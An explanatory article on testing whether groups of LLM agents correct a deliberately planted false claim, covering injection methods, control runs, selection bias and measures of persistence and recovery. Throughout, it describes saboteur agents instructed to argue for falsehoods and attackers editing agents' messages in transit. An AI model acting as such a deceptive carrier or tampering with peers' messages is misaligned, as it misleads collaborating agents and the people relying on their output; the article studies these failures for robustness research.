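# Testing whether groups of AI agents correct a planted error without outside fact-checking

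## What the test asks and what it leaves out

A planted-error test measures whether a group of AI agents can correct a false claim when none of them can look anything up. Suppose three agents are writing the history of a small company that opened in 2016. One drafts a paragraph about the first product. The next adds, "The founders registered the firm in 2015." The third says 2015 will make a good opening line, and the first rewrites its paragraph to fit that date. They have no search engine, company records or human reader. The experimenter planted the wrong year to see whether any agent would object and whether the finished history would still give 2015.

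The test has no settled name or standard protocol. Researchers run versions of it under headings such as faulty agents, misinformation propagation, hallucination cascades and conformity. In all of them, an agent is a large language model (a program trained on a huge body of text to continue a piece of writing) with instructions about its role and a way to exchange messages. Several agents may be copies of one model. A round is one pass in which every agent reads what the others last wrote and writes something new. Many of these tests borrow the format of multi-agent debate, in which the agents first answer a question separately and then revise their answers over several rounds. The wrong year, 2015, is the planted error. The agent that states it is the carrier, and the other two, which are trying to get the history right, are honest agents. An honest agent has adopted the error if it asserts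 2015 as its own view.

A hallucination can look the same as a planted error, but a model can produce one without anybody asking for it. Li, Bagade and colleagues (2024), in *A Debate-Driven Experiment on LLM Hallucinations and Accuracy*, define a hallucination as information that neither the input nor external knowledge supports. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025), a paper on detecting both problems in groups of agents, illustrates the two cases but does not measure them. In its example, three agents write a biography of the computer scientist David S. Johnson. An attacker changes the end of a visiting professorship from 2016 to 2015 in one agent's answer, and in the next round all three give 2015. The other two agents' opening lines, as printed, don't mention the professorship, so neither gives a year that contradicts the false one. In another panel, the error that spreads is a detail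 about Johnson's degree that an agent made up unprompted.

### Running it

The experimenter starts with a task that has a known right answer, such as a maths problem or a multiple-choice question, and uses the stored answers as the answer key. The experimenter also needs a clean run, in which the same group does the same task with no planted error. Without it, the experimenter can't tell how the planted error affected the score. Li and colleagues put one saboteur among GPT-4o-mini agents and gave them TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. The groups scored 78 to 79%, against a baseline of 62%, and the researchers suggested that the saboteur's presence might make the group more robust. But they report no run of the same group without the saboteur, so the discussion alone could account for the whole gain.

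The experimenter then plants the error by instructing an agent, misinforming it or altering its message, and runs the task again. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes one agent faulty at a time without telling the others. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version, pairing every disturbed run with a reference run that has the same question, models and order of messages. The error goes either to all the agents that share an input or to a single one. The reference run need not be correct, which is sensible because groups make mistakes of their own, and the comparison has to separate those from the damage caused by the planted error.

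The agents talk for a preset number of rounds, and the experimenter scores each turn. Final answers alone don't show whether a group never believed the error or adopted it for two rounds and then corrected it. Automatic scoring can mistake a report of an error for belief in it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scores an experiment in which three agents plan a holiday around injected errors, among them a wrong destination. The automated judge had marked agents down for reporting a teammate's mistake. Similarly, a scorer that looks only for the string "2015" will count "I doubt the 2015 date" as adopting the error, even though the agent is questioning it.

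Only the experimenter has the answer key. The group works without it and without external verification, meaning any outside check on the truth, such as a search tool, a compiler, a reference text or a human. This restriction removes much of what a working system might have, so a group that fails the test may do well once it has a search tool. When Yu and colleagues gave document retrieval to the agents their analysis had singled out, in groups built on Qwen models, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over the same groups without retrieval.

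### Where a correction can come from

With outside checks gone, a correction can start from something another member already knows, from a contradiction inside the conversation, or from recalculation.

If the company had been famous, an honest agent might have learned its founding year in training. How much this helps depends on how sure the model is of the fact. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, found that copies of one model tended to give different answers when the model was unsure, and changed them quickly when they talked to each other. When all the copies agreed from the start, it was very difficult to persuade one to change its answer. A planted error should therefore spread more easily when the model is unsure of the fact than when it knows the fact well.

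An agent that knows the right answer also has to give reasons for it. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) reports that when a receiving agent began with a wrong answer, the facts and reasoning in a message kept most of its corrective effect, while a suggested answer without them had little. But facts and reasoning also pushed receivers that had begun with the right answer into error, so an agent carrying the planted error can mislead others with a plausible argument.

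Agents can notice a contradiction without already knowing the facts. If the first agent's paragraph had mentioned a fifth-anniversary party in 2021, that would have conflicted with the year 2015. The holiday-planning experiment contains a similar conflict, since the planner's data covered only part of the trip while its instructions gave the correct length. But a contradiction shows only that something is wrong. The three agents could restore consistency by moving the party to 2020, and the history would then contain two errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and fixing an error as abilities to measure separately, and a contradiction only helps the group detect one.

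Agents can correct an error by recalculating if the premises are still in the conversation. Du and colleagues give the example of a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 595 (175 + 140 + 280). One agent answered 225 and another 595. The first agent then changed its answer to 560, and finally to 595. Its last message only expresses agreement with the other agent, so the transcript doesn't show whether it recalculated or deferred.

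In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents that had read their peers' answers but had not yet written any reasoning, and made them choose an answer. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer, this forced choice already matched the new answer in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when agents revised without seeing peers' answers. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B (52% compared with 35%). Much of the reasoning that looks like recalculation may therefore come after the agent has switched answers.

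The company history in the opening example offers none of these sources. No model learned the year in training, nothing else in the conversation bears on it, and it can't be computed. If the carrier gave the true year, 2016, the honest agents would see the same conversation except for one digit, and they would have no grounds for treating the two years differently. Whatever policy they followed, they would accept both years about equally often. They can still show caution by attributing the date to a colleague or leaving it out, and that is useful to measure. But when a study plants an invented private fact and reports that no agent corrected it, the result comes from the design of the task rather than from the agents.

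*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes a related mathematical argument. Let E be the evidence that the agents receive at the start. If each round depends only on the round before, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality shows that, on average, the agents' outputs can't gain information about E as the rounds go on. Real debates often break this assumption. Du and colleagues, for example, repeated the original problem in every round of their school-maths debates, and Shin's companion result allows for recovery when a protocol does this. The bound also doesn't rule out a correction from what a model learned in training, because that knowledge is not part of E.

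### Hard cases at the boundary

A compiler in a coding team counts as external verification because its output doesn't depend on what any agent believes. It is a limited check, since it rejects malformed code but accepts a valid program that computes the wrong thing. Tests that specify the intended behaviour can catch those errors too. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call a code executor the perfect verifier when such tests are available.

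An agent's name doesn't show whether its team has external verification. Some of the coding teams in the 2025 resilience experiments end with an agent called a tester. A tester that only reads the code and comments on it is one more honest agent, but one that runs the code gives the team external verification. A published recovery rate then no longer measures how well the team corrects errors without outside checking. The same set of tests can be both the answer key the experimenter uses to score the team and a check the team uses on its own work.

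A reviewer that runs on the same model as the rest of the group counts as internal. This can be confusing because the 2023 self-correction paper counts feedback from other models as external. By that definition every group discussion has external feedback, so the paper's main finding, which is about single models, doesn't transfer directly to groups. Batra and colleagues had three copies of one model debate for twelve rounds on questions where they had initially disagreed. By the end, the three together corrected errors about as well as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters would, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reconsidered alone. The study tested three small models, with 8 to 10 billion parameters. A reviewer still differs somewhat from a model rereading its own work, since identical text had more influence when the prompt labelled it as the receiver's own earlier answer than when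 it was labelled as a peer's.

Whether a document that every agent has counts as a reference text depends on its contents. If it gives the founding year, it is a reference text, and the experiment tests whether agents consult what they have. If it supplies only premises, like the maths problem above, it is part of the task, and the agents still have to work out the answer. Results of the first kind should be reported separately from those of groups with no reference text, but they are informative because agents that have the evidence don't necessarily use it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines why errors persist in a single handoff between two agents when the receiving agent has enough evidence to correct them.

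In the saboteur experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the moderator was one of the honest agents and chose the final answer without seeing the answer key, so it was internal to the group. A moderator who knows the correct answer and tells the group provides external verification, and what the group does next shows only whether it accepts a correction.

A moderator who ends the discussion once the answer is right is giving the group outside feedback, even without announcing anything. When Huang, Chen and colleagues used the correct label to decide when GPT-3.5 should stop revising, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the label, one round of revision lowered it to 38.1% instead. The number of rounds is therefore fixed in advance.

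### Debate and self-correction since 2023

Du and colleagues proposed debate in May 2023 as a way to make answers more accurate. They planted no errors, but hoped that copies of a model would eliminate one another's hallucinations. With three agents, two rounds and GPT-3.5 (the March 2023 version), accuracy on biographies of computer scientists was 73.8%, compared with 66.0% for a single agent. In some cases every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one. The researchers also noted that debates sometimes settled on wrong answers, which the agents then confidently affirmed.

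In October of that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues asked single models to review their own answers with no outside feedback. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of review, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three quarters of the problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The researchers also reran the debate method on the full GSM8K test set. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

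Later work has mostly confirmed the doubt about debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% on a hard set of exam questions when each copy corrected itself in isolation and 60.7% when the copies debated. Batra and colleagues found that debate beat simple voting by about one point in two of their three models, with an inconclusive result in the third. In all three, debate also produced more unanimous wrong answers than solitary reflection did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested newer models, including the GPT-5.6 family, on opinion questions with no right answer. Members kept their original option in at least 92% of comparisons, even though some were told to be hostile. This result doesn't measure accuracy, but it raises the question of how much members argue in a debate.

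More recent results weaken the 2023 verdict on self-correction. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the results. The largest gain was on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large's score on these problems rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model made harmful revisions on more than 2.1% of them. On general reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, the highest rate of harmful revisions was 13.25%, by Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of one reasoning benchmark, where it corrected 12.75% of its answers. Unaided correction seems to work best when a model can recalculate, and much less well when it can rely only on its own judgement.

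None of these rates carries over directly to a planted error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that weaker models fixed their own mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one did, and suggests that a strong model's remaining mistakes are the deep ones. A planted error need not be deep. If it is a slip that the honest agents would never have made themselves, they could correct it more often than their self-correction rates suggest.

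## How the false claim is planted and what it is compared with

An experimenter can plant the wrong year in the company history by telling one agent to write 2015, giving it a forged registration document, or changing 2016 to 2015 in its message before the others read it. The experimenter can also put 2015 in the task description that all three agents receive. With the first three methods, the other agents may read the same sentence, but if one of them objects, the response of the agent that sent it will depend on the method used.

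### Getting the error into the conversation

An agent instructed to be wrong is the easiest carrier to set up. It usually repeats the claim in every round and invents arguments for it, so the honest agents are sure to hear it. But it may never give up the claim, however good the objections are. The group would then finish without full agreement even if every honest agent had rejected 2015, so the score should count only the honest agents' positions. Another solution is to remove the carrier, so that any later repetition of the error comes from the honest agents. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), which gives each agent part of the evidence, reports that honest agents may go on relaying false evidence after the deceiver has left the group.

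Agents instructed to make a false claim sometimes refuse. In the deception test of *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.20 made a false claim in over 99% of transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 69% of its transcripts and made a false claim in 39%, so some evidently contain both. If a study counts refusals as runs with a planted error, its groups will look better at correcting errors than they are.

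A sincere carrier is an agent that is given false material but otherwise tries to do the task correctly. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) ran three-agent debates on commonsense, moral and factual questions, using Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. They gave some agents a short false passage as extra information, without warning them that it might be wrong. When one agent had the passage, it stated the intended wrong answer in its first turn in only 30 to 64% of debates, depending on the model and task. In the other debates, the agent had the passage but the error hadn't yet reached the conversation.

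Sincere carriers can also change their minds. In five-agent debates on the commonsense questions, 10 to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer had the right one at their last turn. Such corrections would rarely appear in an experiment with an instructed carrier.

Some experiments mix the two methods. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* re-scores a holiday-planning study in which the booking agent's prompt contained the wrong destination and an instruction to report it in every update. The advisor's prompt contained weather for the wrong month but no instruction to repeat it, so the advisor was free to drop the error.

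The two kinds of carrier can look identical to other agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) takes the word "Byzantine" from distributed computing, where it describes members of a network that send unreliable information. The paper separates faulty agents, which follow the rules but make mistakes, from adversarial agents, which break the rules, and assumes that the other members can't tell which is which. If so, honest agents should react to the first false message in the same way whoever sent it. Differences should appear in later rounds, when one carrier gives up the claim and the other doesn't.

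Altering a message in transit gives the experimenter the most control over the wording, because they can change a single digit and leave the rest as the agent wrote it. But the sender still has its original answer. In a second version of the David S. Johnson example by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker changes the year only in the agent's message. The other two agents then give 2015 while the sender still gives 2016, so the conversation contains a contradiction that they could notice. In their resilience experiments, Huang, Zhou and colleagues automated this method with AutoInject, which edits an agent's messages. They also used AutoTransform, which rewrites an agent's instructions.

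If the whole group starts from a false premise, no single agent carries the error, and perhaps no agent's first answer contradicts it. Yu and colleagues call this common exposure, in contrast to the localized exposure of a single agent. Common exposure tests whether agents resist false material in their own instructions or documents, not whether they resist a false claim from another agent, so its results shouldn't be averaged with those from localized exposure.

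The way the false claim is planted can also change how models rank. Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted false claims from one set of tasks in three places: one agent's prompt, a document store shared by all the agents, and the output of a simulated tool. GPT-4o groups completed 56% of tasks when the claim was in a prompt, the lowest of four models, and 76% when it came from the tool, the second highest. DeepSeek-V3 groups completed the most tasks in all three cases, but fewer with the shared documents (72%) than with the prompt (84%) or the tool (86%).

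### Choosing the claim

Those tasks belong to a dataset called MisinfoTask, which requires the false claim to contradict something the model should already know from training. A false statement about a well-known programming language would meet this requirement, but the invented founding year in the company history would not, since no agent could know the true year.

The dataset has 108 tasks, such as planning how a country could move to renewable energy. GPT-4o drafted them and the researchers reviewed them by hand. Each task comes with four to eight false but plausible arguments, so the experiment tests resistance to a claim backed by arguments as well as to a bare claim. The groups completed 87.47% of the tasks without the planted claim and 67.70% on average with it. A judging model also scored how closely each final answer matched the aim of the false claim, from 0 to 10. The average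 was 4.71 with the planted claim and 1.28 without it, so an answer can resemble the error even when nobody has planted it.

Experimenters who expect a model to know that a claim is false are still making an assumption. They can check it by asking each model the question alone and keeping the claims that it rejects. One result from Li, Mi and colleagues suggests that missing knowledge wasn't the main problem. When they added a correcting agent that relied on its own knowledge, the match score for claims planted in a prompt fell from 4.88 to 3.50. Giving that agent the true facts lowered the score only slightly further, to 3.32.

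The claim also has to be believable and relevant to the question. Becker and colleagues rewrote their false passages in eight styles, including rumour, satire and propaganda, and the style made little difference to how often a single agent went wrong. Relevance mattered much more. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Filler text, irrelevant truths and irrelevant falsehoods changed it by at most 6 points, apart from one case in which an irrelevant falsehood lowered GLM-4.7's accuracy on the moral questions by 19 points.

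An edited message can be easy to detect if it doesn't sound like the agent that supposedly wrote it. *CORRECT* (2025) therefore instructs the editing model to base the planted error on a real one, keep the agent's style and format, and choose a mistake the agent could plausibly make.

### Timing, speaking order and warnings

Li, Mi and colleagues plant the false claim in the first round, which gives it the most time to spread and the group the most time to correct it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that errors nobody planted peak in the second round, when agents first react to one another. Later rounds had fewer new errors, though many groups spent them failing to fix the old ones. An experiment that plants errors only in first answers doesn't directly test errors that first appear in the second round.

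A late error leaves little room for correction. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) tested this in the reasoning of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on school maths problems. A wrong number in the last of four steps lowered accuracy by 51.69%, compared with 14.64% for a wrong number in the second step. A group might correct a late error better than a single model, but not if the false claim arrives after every agent has spoken.

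Speaking order matters for a similar reason, and *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) lists it among the factors that might change a debate's outcome. In one version of the debates by Becker and colleagues, the last speaker's final answer counted as the group's answer, so a carrier that spoke last decided the outcome even if it persuaded no other agent. The researchers therefore randomized the carrier's position for each question, and its answer spread much more often when it spoke last.

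Experimenters also have to decide whether to warn the agents. When all three agents had the false passage, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The gain was up to 18 points when the agents voted and up to 28 when the last speaker decided. With a true passage or none, the researchers found no clear loss of accuracy from the warning when the agents voted. Experimenters who warn the agents are therefore testing a more guarded group.

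A warning about other agents may do more harm. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of honest agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. With Qwen3-14B, 59.1% of runs succeeded when the prompt mentioned possible saboteurs, and 75.4% succeeded when the prompt, as printed, told the agents that nobody was malicious. A prompt that left the subject out might produce a success rate anywhere between the two. The task had no correct number, so these rates measure how often the agents agreed and not how accurate they were.

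### Keeping only the errors that worked

Suppose an experimenter plants one error in each of 100 runs, and the agents correct it in 60. If the experimenter keeps only the 40 runs in which the task failed, the agents will seem unable to correct errors, but the recovery rate is zero because of how the experimenter chose the runs.

For *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with tasks that systems of GPT-4o-mini agents had solved with the models' randomness set to zero. They then used a language model to insert errors, either by changing what an agent read or by replacing what it wrote, and kept a run only if the system failed. This suited their purpose, which was to collect 9,533 failures and train models to identify the agent responsible and its type of error. But the collection can't be used to estimate how often groups recover, because it excludes the runs in which they did.

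The researchers report that injections caused a failure 76.5% of the time in a debate system and 34.1% of the time in DyLAN, a system that changes the connections between agents as it runs. The collection therefore leaves out about a quarter of the injections in the first system and two thirds in the second, including every case in which the agents corrected the error and completed the task. The rates also aren't a fair way to rank the systems, because the researchers corrupted an average of 1.9 of the 3 agents in the debates and 2.9 of the 4 in DyLAN. In both systems, most of a group's members were usually carriers.

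Starting from solved tasks can introduce a smaller bias. A group may have barely solved a task, so any change to its messages might have made it fail. An experimenter could measure this by rewording messages without adding an error.

Selecting the material in advance does less damage. For their debates, Becker and colleagues kept only the passages that two judging models confirmed as supporting the intended wrong answer. On the factual and moral questions, the passages also had to contradict the right answer. This left 98 of 381 factual questions, 114 of 379 moral ones and 183 of 382 commonsense ones. The groups could still succeed or fail on these questions, so recovery remained measurable. But the selected passages were unusually effective, lowering a single agent's accuracy on the moral questions by 57 to 81 points, compared with 27 to 43 points for the full set.

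Dropping the debates in which a sincere carrier never stated the wrong answer can exaggerate how readily errors spread. If the agents are copies of one model, the passage probably misleads the carrier most often on questions where the other copies are also easy to mislead, so the remaining debates would over-represent those questions. The safest course is to report the results with and without the excluded debates.

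### What each comparison isolates

A clean run, with no planted claim, shows how often the group fails anyway. But if the carrier, the agent that introduces the false claim, replaces an honest agent, the group loses a useful member and gains a harmful one. A single comparison with the clean run can't separate these two effects. A calculation shows how large they can be before any discussion.

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time independently of the others, and the majority decides. The group is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

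0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, or 78.4%.

If one honest agent is removed and ties are settled by a coin toss, the remaining two are both right 49% of the time and split 42% of the time, so the group scores 49 + 21 = 70%. If the empty place is then filled by a carrier that always votes for the wrong answer, the group is right only when both honest agents are, which is 49% of the time.

Accuracy has fallen by 29.4 points without any persuasion. Losing a member accounts for 8.4 of those points, and the carrier's vote accounts for the other 21. If the same three agents discuss the question and then score 40%, the discussion has lowered accuracy by another 9 points. If they score 60%, the discussion has raised accuracy by 11 points, though they still do much worse than the clean group. Real agents, especially copies of one model, don't make independent mistakes, so an experimenter has to run these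 groups rather than calculate their scores.

The most important comparison for judging a debate is a vote without discussion. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* raises the question of whether reported gains come from debating or from taking the majority of several answers. When the debate includes a planted error, the voters must receive it too. Becker and colleagues drew three separate answers from a model, supplying the false passage for as many of them as there were misinformed agents in the matching debate, and took the majority. With one misinformed agent, debate did no better than this vote.

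Comparing the group with a single agent shows whether the group is worth having, but the single agent needs the same instructions as the group. On the factual questions, the debate's system prompt lowered Llama-3.3's accuracy from 64% to 53% even when the model answered alone. If the researchers had tested the single agent only without that prompt, they might have blamed the discussion for the 11-point loss.

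If the carrier gets no passage in the clean run, the comparison mixes the effect of the falsehood with the effect of having more to read. Giving it a true passage on the same subject removes this problem. For single agents, results with a relevant true passage and a relevant false one differed by 20 to 44 points.

Some experimenters add carriers instead of replacing honest agents. Berdoz and colleagues kept eight honest agents and added one to four saboteurs. This keeps the number of honest agents constant but makes the group larger, which also affects the results. In their runs without saboteurs, the rate of successful agreement fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Experimenters who add a carrier therefore need a second clean run with an honest agent added instead.

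### One saboteur among GPT-4o-mini agents

The experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much these comparisons matter. They formed groups of three, four and five GPT-4o-mini agents. In each group, they told one agent, the saboteur, to give false but plausible answers and the others to answer truthfully. The truthful agents knew that saboteurs might be present, but not which agents or how many. The groups debated TruthfulQA questions, each with one correct option, for two rounds, and then an honest moderator chose the final answer.

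| Questions | Baseline | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.94% | 78.72% | 77.69% | 78.93% |
| History | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weather | 100% | 28.57% | 42.86% | 28.57% |
| Psychology | 16.67% | 85.71% | 85.71% | 85.71% |
| Superstitions | 38.46% | 66.67% | 73.33% | 86.67% |

The researchers report no debate in which an honest agent took the saboteur's place, so they can't attribute the gain over the baseline to the saboteur. If such a group had scored 85%, that would mean the saboteur lowered the score. A score of 70% would have given some support to their suggestion that the saboteur made the others justify their answers better. The discussion itself, the warning or the moderator's final review could also have raised the score.

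The researchers don't explain how they produced the baseline, though it is presumably one GPT-4o-mini agent answering alone. The baseline has no score for two question categories that the groups did answer, so the overall figures may cover different questions. The Superstitions scores also suggest different numbers of questions, since the smallest whole numbers that give 38.46% are 5 out of 13, while those that give 86.67% are 13 out of 15.

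Their discussion of the categories also conflicts with their own table. They contrast scores of 100% in History and Weather with 16.67% in Psychology, but all three are baseline scores. With a saboteur present, History fell to 0% and Weather to between 29% and 43%, while Psychology rose to 85.71%. Unless the table's columns are mislabelled, their conclusion that groups do best on factual, well-defined questions rests partly on results from before any debate. The table doesn't give the number of questions in each category, so the large drop in History may reflect only a few questions. The Weather scores would fit 2 or 3 correct answers out of 7.

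Overall accuracy hardly changed as the saboteur's share of the group fell from a third to a fifth. This may be because the moderator, always an honest agent, made the final choice. The saboteur could therefore lower the score only by influencing the moderator, directly or through the other agents. The reported scores cover only the moderator's choices, so they don't show whether any other honest agent ever adopted a false answer.

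## How persistence and stability are measured

To find out whether honest agents adopted an error and later dropped it, an experimenter has to record every agent's position in every round. Suppose a carrier plants a wrong answer in each of 20 dialogues. Each dialogue covers a different maths problem and has three honest agents and five rounds, and the carrier always speaks first. Of the 60 honest agents, 18 give the planted answer in round 1, 24 in round 2, 15 in round 3, and 12 in both round 4 and round 5. In every round, the rest give the right answer. Between rounds 1 and 2, 9 agents switch to the planted answer and 3 abandon it. In 14 of the dialogues, at least one honest agent gives the planted answer in at least one round. Six of those 14 end clean, which means no honest agent gives the planted answer in the last round.

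The table applies the main measures to these invented numbers. The carrier's own answers never count.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate in round t, A(t) | honest agents asserting the error in round t ÷ all honest agents | 24/60 = 40% at the peak, in round 2 |
| Persistence at round t | A(t) in a round after the peak | 12/60 = 20% in round 5 |
| Half-life | rounds from the peak until A(t) is half the peak | 2 rounds |
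| Recovery rate | dialogues that adopted the error and ended clean ÷ dialogues that adopted it | 6/14 = 43% |
| Harmful revision rate | agents changing from right to wrong ÷ agents that were right | 9/42 = 21%, rounds 1 to 2 |
| Beneficial revision rate | agents changing from wrong to right ÷ agents that were wrong | 3/18 = 17%, rounds 1 to 2 |
| Stability | honest agents keeping their position between two rounds ÷ all honest agents | 48/60 = 80%, rounds 1 to 2 |
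| Resilience | score with the planted error ÷ score in the clean run | depends on the clean run |

Some agents may reach the planted answer without the carrier. If 3 of the 60 give it in the clean run, the carrier accounts for only 35 of the 40 percentage points of peak adoption. The peak understates how many agents ever gave the planted answer. Eighteen agents gave it in round 1 and another 9 adopted it in round 2, so at least 27 (45%) gave it at some point.

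### How long an error lasts

In this example, the twelve agents give a persistence of 20% as a share of all the honest agents, or 50% as a share of the 24 that held the error at its peak. A published figure therefore means little unless the researchers state which denominator they used.

The half-life is two rounds because the number of agents holding the error falls from 24 in round 2 to 12 in round 4. The number then stays at 12, whereas a constant rate of decline would leave about 71% of the agents each round, or eight or nine in round 5. A half-life describes the whole decline only if the rate is constant, so it's safer to publish A(t) for every round. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which tracks a single false claim through each agent and round, does fit one constant decay rate to each experimental setting, and that rate combines forgetting, self-correction and external verification.

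An error may also last because the carrier repeats it every round. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) removes this influence by tracking a false claim after the agents that fabricated it have withdrawn.

The recovery rate excludes the six dialogues in which no honest agent ever adopted the error, so it is a fair measure of correction but a poor way to rank systems. Suppose a second system adopts the error in only 4 of 20 dialogues and recovers in 1. Its recovery rate is 25%, well below the 43% in the example, yet it ends with the error in 3 dialogues instead of 8. The few errors that a resistant group adopts are probably the hardest to correct. Researchers should therefore publish the adoption and recovery rates together.

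The result also depends on how researchers define recovery and how many turns they score. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026) tested single models rather than groups in 15-turn conversations, introducing a false claim at turn 5 and scoring turns 5 to 15. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted the claim in 500 conversations, so it has no recovery rate. GLM-4.5-Air adopted it in 182 conversations and recovered in 94.5% of them, but it asserted the claim in an average of 7 of the 11 scored turns in those conversations (1,278 turns in total). A model can therefore have a high recovery rate and still assert the error in most of the scored turns. A longer conversation might give a different rate, because a model that first adopts a claim in turn 14 has only one turn left to correct it.

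In the MisinfoTask experiments, the planted claim lowered task completion from 87.47% to 67.70%, a resilience of 77%. This ratio can make a weak group look resilient. On four-option questions, a group that falls from 30% to 25% correct keeps 83% of its score, even though it would also get 25% by guessing.

### Harmful changes and the choice of denominator

The table divides harmful changes by the number of agents that were right and beneficial changes by the number that were wrong, because only those agents could make each kind of change. Researchers can instead divide harmful changes by all changes. In the example, 9 of the 12 changes between rounds 1 and 2 are harmful, or 75%. If a more persuasive carrier led 18 agents to adopt the error while 6 abandoned it, the share would still be 75%, but the group would have lost 43% of its right answers instead of 21%.

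Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, found this effect in debates between three copies of Llama-3.1-70B on hard maths problems. Their harmful-revision rate is the share of changed answers that end up wrong. It was 89.1% without a saboteur and 87.2% when one copy was a saboteur, so by this measure the saboteur seemed to do no damage. Their flip rate is the share of problems, among those every honest agent had right at the start, on which at least one honest agent finished wrong. It rose from 13.6% without a saboteur to 30.8% with one.

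The harmful-revision rate covers only the first revision, while the flip rate runs to the end of the debate, so some of the extra harm may have come in later rounds. Nilayam and colleagues also count a change from one wrong answer to another as harmful, whereas the table's definition treats it as neither harmful nor beneficial. Their 89.1% is therefore not comparable with a harmful-revision rate from a study that counts only changes from right to wrong answers.

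### Agreement on a wrong answer

In the example, 12 agents hold the error in both round 4 and round 5. If no agent changes its answer between those rounds, stability is 100% and the error is still there. The total would also stay at 12 if all of those agents dropped the error and 12 others adopted it, but stability would then be 60%. An experimenter who saves only the totals can't tell these cases apart.

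Stability and agreement are easy to measure because neither requires an answer key, but neither establishes that an answer is correct. Suppose that in round 5 the 12 agents holding the error are spread over 8 dialogues, with all three honest agents wrong in two dialogues and only one wrong in each of the other six. The honest agents agree with one another in 14 dialogues, the 12 in which none of them holds the error and the two in which all of them do. Someone who trusted every unanimous group would get a wrong answer from one in seven of them. *When Truth Is Distributed* reports real cases of false consensus, in which agents adopted false testimony more readily than true testimony even though both were in the discussion.

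Falling agreement can be a sign that a group is correcting its error. When one agent in a unanimously wrong group returns to the right answer, stability and agreement fall but accuracy rises. A rule that ends the discussion once everyone agrees would stop such a group before the correction.

### What published names refer to

Several published measures resemble those in the table but are defined differently. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a "reality shift rate", which is a harmful revision rate for one model facing scripted peers. Of the questions that the model answers correctly alone, it is the share that the model gets wrong after reading the peers' messages. Any wrong answer counts, including one that no peer suggested, so this isn't an adoption rate.

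The hallucination persistence ratio comes from *MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for medical models. A judge model counts the unsupported claims that a model introduces and how many of them reappear in later turns. The ratio is the second count divided by the first. It resembles persistence, except that the claims come from the model itself instead of being planted. It doesn't measure duration, since a claim that the model repeats once and then withdraws counts the same as one that reaches the final diagnosis. Ding and colleagues exclude cases in which the model introduced no unsupported claims, because the denominator would be zero.

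In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one agent explains the right answer to a TruthfulQA question, another argues for a false one, and a judge model chooses between them. The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge chooses the false answer. It does not measure persistence or revision, because there is only one turn and the rate does not account for what the judge would have answered without the arguments. A wrong choice may therefore be the judge's own mistake rather than a change in its answer.

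Agarwal and Khanna also weight each choice by the judge's confidence. They divide its total confidence on the questions it got wrong by its total confidence on all questions. If a judge is wrong on 3 of 10 questions with a confidence of 0.9, and right on the other 7 with a confidence of 0.45, the unweighted rate is 30% and the weighted rate is 46% (2.7 ÷ 5.85). The weighted rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before.

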